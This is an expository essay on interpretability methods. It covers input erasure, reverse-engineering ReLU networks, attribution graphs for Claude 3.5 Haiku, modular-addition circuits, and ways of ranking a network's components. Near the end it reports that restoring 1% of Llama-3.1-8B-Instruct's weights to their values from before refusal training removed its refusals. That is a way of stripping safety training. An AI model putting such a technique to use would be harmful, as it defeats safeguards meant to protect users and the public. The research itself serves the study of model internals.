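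But an explanation of one prediction uses very few runs of the network. Erasing each word of a five-word review in turn takes six, including the one on the full text. The argument from functional equivalence only needs another network that gives the same six scores, and that network may behave differently on every other text. Two networks from real training runs will seldom give exactly the same six scores. But the scores would identify the computation only if no other computation could produce them, and He and colleagues prove that, among the systems they study, every recurrent network has a non-recurrent counterpart that behaves identically at any chosen delay.

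A stronger objection is that outputs can reveal a network's weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) studies networks built from relu units. The output of such a network is linear except at boundaries where some unit switches between zero and a positive value. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat, and its position gives the unit's weights up to a constant factor. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between them. An algorithm can find these boundaries by querying the network along many lines, and work out the network layer by layer.

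Rolnick and Körding prove that this method recovers the number of layers and units, and the weights of the hidden layers, except for the order of the units and the scale of their weights. The proof requires that the boundaries of connected units intersect, and it allows for rare exceptions. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. A network's outputs can therefore sometimes reveal something about its internal structure.

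The method needs inputs that can take any real value, because it follows a boundary in tiny steps. Someone who can only submit text must jump from one word to another. If a = b = 0.5 in the networks for "yes" and "no", the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1, so this one fractional input distinguishes them. Mask optimization uses such inputs by blending word vectors with a filler, but text can't supply them because a reply can't contain a fraction of a word.

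Even unlimited access to fractional inputs leaves some pairs unseparated. Consider a third network, with direct connections from the inputs to the output:

b − a + 2 relu(a − b)

The third network equals the difference network for all real values of a and b. For the reply "yes", both output 1, but switching off the unit relu(a − b) makes the difference network output 0 and the third network output −1. This doesn't contradict Rolnick and Körding's theorem, which covers networks without such direct connections. They also acknowledge that some networks have further equivalents.

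### Explanations that involve the inside of the network

Some methods that return an input segment rely on more than outputs. The select-then-predict design of Jain and colleagues ensures that the predictor receives only the highlighted snippet. A network that reads the whole text could produce exactly the same outputs. We know that the predictor received only the snippet from how the system is built, not from the highlight.

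The guarantee also covers only which words reach the predictor, not how the predictor uses them. Suppose a selector passes on "yes" and "no" from the input "yes and no". The highlight would be the same whether the predictor was the difference network or the counting network.

Gradient methods use a network's weights and hidden values in their calculations, but the resulting gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Two networks that give the same outputs for all real-valued input vectors therefore have the same gradients wherever those gradients exist. If the networks agree only on actual texts, their gradients can differ, because a gradient measures how the score would change if a word's vector moved slightly, to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

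The premise that an explanation method uses only a network's outputs is false for relevance propagation and for the decomposition of an LSTM's hidden state. Both can give different results for two networks that produce the same output for every input. But we can't tell how the networks differ just from a difference between their explanations. For example, we can't tell from the attributions of 2 and −1 for the network g that it subtracts 1 before the first relu. Other networks could have the same attributions, and a different rule for constants would change them.

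### Ruling out mechanisms without identifying one

A network's outputs can show that a proposed mechanism is wrong, even if we don't examine its hidden values. McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences test a shortcut in which the network predicts that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. A network that used only this shortcut would get every swapped pair wrong, so the copy of BERT that scored 66.2% can't be using it alone. The copy that scored 0% gave the answers the shortcut would give, but other internal computations could produce the same answers.

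In the two-word task, a network that outputs only 0 or 1 can compute any of 16 functions. Erasing each word of "yes and no" in turn reveals the output for three of the four inputs, which leaves two functions, "exactly one word" and "not both". Querying the empty reply decides between them. The four queries together rule out 15 of the 16 functions and every mechanism that computes one of those 15, such as detecting "yes". They don't help to choose among the difference network, the counting network and the third network, because all three compute the remaining function.

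An input explanation therefore reveals something about internal computation. It narrows the possibilities to mechanisms that produce the observed scores, and a well-chosen test can narrow them a lot. The argument proves only that the explanation doesn't determine which of the remaining mechanisms the network uses. Belinkov and Glass's phrase "do not shed much light" is a stronger claim than this, but weaker than saying that such explanations reveal nothing. Whether it is accurate depends on how many plausible mechanisms a test excludes, which the existence of equivalent networks doesn't settle. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that because an explanation simplifies, somebody can always construct a case where it isn't faithful. They would rather know how faithful it is for particular models and inputs.

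Evidence from inside a network can also leave many descriptions of its mechanism open. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on this same two-word function and had full access to its inside. They found 85 different parts of the network that each computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each part as a series of logical steps. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar multiplicity in language models. Internal evidence still excludes some descriptions that no text can. For example, an output of 2 after switching off one hidden unit rules out the difference network, which no set of replies could do.

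## What measurements inside a network add

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An explanation by input segments would probably highlight "Dallas", "state" and "capital", and all three may well matter. A person would usually think of Texas first, but no highlight can show whether the model does something similar, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt. The model might instead have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

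Editing the prompt doesn't show whether a model gets from Dallas to Austin by first identifying Texas or by recalling a memorized pair. If the prompt names Oakland instead, the model could reach the right answer, "Sacramento", through California or by having memorized that pair too. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find a hidden state that represents Texas and change it while "Dallas" stays in the prompt.

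### Erasing hidden units

The simplest internal intervention, similar to word erasure, is to set one hidden number to zero and measure how much the loss changes. Li and colleagues did this with small networks that labeled words by part of speech, among other tasks. Each network had two layers of 50 units between the word vectors and the output.

In the word vectors, a few numbers had most of the importance. In the higher layers, importance was spread more evenly across the units, and the scores were generally lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the final decision depends less on any single unit in those layers.

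A unit may score low even though the network uses it, because another unit may hold the same information, just as "superb" and "brilliant" could stand in for each other. A number in a word vector can also score high without being necessary for the task. With GloVe, a common set of word vectors, one number dominated the scores on almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, a second number dominated instead. Removing both and retraining did not lower accuracy. Both numbers correlated with word frequency.

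Unit erasure measures how strongly the output depends on a hidden unit, but it doesn't reveal what the unit represents. If a network spreads its information over many units, there may be no single unit that represents Texas.

### Building an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates the Dallas prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between a prompt and an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

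In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. A single MLP unit often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has far more units, called features, but only a small fraction are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

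For layer l, the transcoder computes

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the token's vector, aₗ holds the values of the features at that layer, and ŷₗ approximates the MLP's output yₗ. The matrices W and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and yₗ, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Researchers then name a feature by reading texts in which it is active.

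For one prompt, they build the graph as follows:

1. Run the original model, and record its attention patterns and the active features.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed, and add an "error node" wherever the features don't fully reproduce an MLP's output.
3. Compute the direct effect of each active feature on later features and on the output.
4. Remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the output. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behavior explained.
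5. Group related features by hand, such as all those about Texas.

The effect in step 3 is the value of the earlier feature times the weight that connects it to the later one:

effect of s on t = aₛ · w(s→t)

A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of all the effects on it. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has the value 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "say a capital" feature has the value 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 to the same feature. Multiplying each value by its weight gives contributions of 1.2 and 0.6, so the "Austin" feature receives 1.8 from these two.

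The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". It also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip the "Texas" step.

With the error nodes included, the substitute reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only for the one prompt. Two systems can also produce the same output through different computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model.

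### Replacing Texas with California

The researchers first suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. These effects matched the predictions made from the graph.

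For the main test, the researchers ran the prompt about Oakland and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although its input still contained "Dallas".

This is good evidence that the model internally represents which state is involved and that later steps use this representation to choose a capital. A network that only had the memorized link would have no such representation to replace. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through the Texas representation and how much through the memorized link, because a strong enough "California" signal could override both.

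Internal interventions can put a network in states that don't occur in normal operation, much as masking can give it text unlike its usual input. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its value, although features are never negative in normal operation. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger signal to change the answer. However, the researchers named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't fit the groups to the results.

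### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. Several of the method's gaps come from the substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues ran the substitute without error nodes on test prompts, leaving out those on which the original model was wrong or very confident. The largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the prompts.

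Error nodes account for this gap in the graph, but nobody can interpret them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a misspelled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally". Attention presumably picked out that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this, so here it adds little to what a highlight on "Sally" would show. A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that published both papers, adds explanations of attention to the graphs and describes this as a significant improvement, though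 many questions about attention remain open.

The substitute model can also skip steps. In a prompt that pairs cities with countries, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so its graph lacked this interaction. If the interaction occurs in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong to omit it.

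Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Changes to the substitute and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The tests of individual mechanisms were also coarse, because the researchers changed whole groups of features and usually reported the layer where the change had the largest effect.

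### Two ways to add on a clock

A small task with a known answer makes it easier to see what different measurements establish. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A 12-hour clock works the same way, with 10 + 3 = 1. Every answer depends on both numbers, so highlighting the input doesn't show how a network adds them.

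The networks usually place the numbers on circles. Number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing, and one network may use several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to continue. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the average. The scores for a possible answer c are

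Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock with one circle, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other and their average is close to the center. For exact opposites, such as 1 and 7, the average is the center, so every answer scores 0. Adding circles with other spacings can correct such failures.

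Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention, which they call Model B, with one whose attention was constant, Model A. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Scores.** They divided the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends on the difference, as in the Pizza. Model A had 0.17 and Model B 0.85.
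- **Gradients.** The Pizza uses only the average, so a small change to either number's vector should affect the score in the same way. The average similarity between the two gradients was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.
- **Single circles.** They cut the number vectors down to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

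Only the last of these alters anything inside the network. The first needs only the scores for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The two networks can give the same answers with different scores, so they aren't functionally equivalent, and someone who knew both formulas could have told them apart from their scores alone. The hard part was coming up with the Pizza formula, which highlighting parts of the input would not have suggested.

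The internal account also leaves a smaller part of the network unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the MLP's outputs for every possible input. This establishes what the MLP computes but not how.

Researchers also dispute whether the two networks use different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

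A prime number such as 59 can't be split like this, but the networks do something similar. Each unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and a few circles with different spacings together single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. They also found that the number of spacings grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus (here 59).

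Both descriptions can be right, because the networks combine the two inputs differently yet narrow down the answer in the same way. Anyone who claims that two networks "reason differently" therefore has to specify a level of description, and internal measurements don't determine which level to use.

### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux and colleagues held the level of description fixed, so their results are harder to reconcile. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. It was small enough that they could check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They tested two common strategies for explaining a network.

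The first strategy, which finds a circuit and then interprets it, produced the 85 circuits that each compute the function with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, the researchers looked for ways to assign a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to every unit so that the unit's values matched the operation. They found 45,543 explanations in total.

The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for hidden units that could hold its intermediate results. The researchers tried only two algorithms. One checks for "at least one, but not both", and the other, like the difference network, checks for either input without the other. To test each match, they replaced the units' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. The swap of Texas for California follows the same idea. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in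 a total of 159 placements.

Finding 85 circuits doesn't show that the network has 85 rival mechanisms. Running a circuit alone tests whether it is sufficient, and a network with spare capacity can contain many sufficient circuits, just as a review can contain several sufficient phrases. The second result is more serious because a test based on interventions also failed to distinguish between two algorithms.

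The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

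Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. On this view, the Texas explanation is good because the swap works. Another is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it account for every hidden state or justify leaving it out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since a rival explanation may need only one more unit. They accept that large language models might differ from their small networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

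### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, approach this problem by testing whether two networks share an interpretation. This is easier than working out what the interpretation is, which their test doesn't require.

Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. It then checks whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of states are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other fairly accurately. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the test can't distinguish the two networks.

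To test the score, Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four designs sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 variants of each design, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same design scored high, pairs with different sorting designs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting design averaged only 0.01. So the score can reflect broad similarity as well as an exact match.

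They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

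The method still needs a circuit for each model, because the circuit determines which parts the method may change. If many circuits pass the usual tests, choosing a different one could change the variants and therefore the score. A high score also doesn't show what the shared mechanism is.

### Ranking components and weights

Other researchers measure which internal components matter to an output, much as a heat map shows which words matter. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computation different methods need. Replacing one component at a time takes a separate run for each, and testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ runs. Gradients cover all components in one backward pass but can miss the ones that affect the output.

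Their method learns a score s for each component. At each training step it draws a number k and gives each component the mask value

α = σ(s + c)

where c makes the mask values add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Each component then takes a blend of its normal value and its value for a contrasting input, and training adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k varies, one ranking serves for circuits of every size.

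Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating circuits, while the next-best method scored 1.95. They warn that the benchmark's measure has no upper limit and mostly rewards large circuits, so they added a measure that gives small circuits more weight, and their method also did well on it.

Researchers have also ranked a network's weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a base model that was trained further, in part to refuse certain requests. Restoring 1% of its weights to their values from before that training removed the refusals while keeping its other abilities. Examining parts of a prompt could not show this, and a developer could use the result directly. But neither a list of weights nor a list of words explains how the model recognizes a request it should refuse.

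### What each kind of evidence costs

| Measurement | Access needed | Main cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing input words | Text in, scores out | One run per word | How the output depends on each word |
| Erasing hidden units | Ability to change hidden values | One run per unit | How the output depends on each unit |
| Attribution graph | Weights and hidden values | Training a substitute model, then hours of analysis | A hypothesis about intermediate steps |
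| Swapping a hidden state | Ability to change hidden values | Finding the right state, then a few runs | That the state affects the output as predicted |
| Comparing two networks | Hidden values and a circuit for each | Finding the circuits | Whether they probably share a mechanism |
| Learned ranking of components | Weights and gradients | Thousands of training steps | Which parts are enough to preserve a behavior |

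Deleting a planted instruction takes less work than any method further down the table and tests more directly whether the instruction changed an answer. An attribution graph is worth the extra work when the question is about a step that doesn't correspond to any word in the input. Once the substitute model has been built, Lindsey and colleagues usually understand a successful graph within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer.

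The main obstacle to measuring inside a network is often lack of access to the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so outsiders can repeat the Oakland prompt but not the swap. They can run the method on open models, however. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions of the method.

The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. Lindsey and colleagues found the "California" features by changing a word in the prompt. They then swapped those features into the network during a run whose prompt still named Dallas, which they could not have done by editing the text, and judged the result by the word the model produced.
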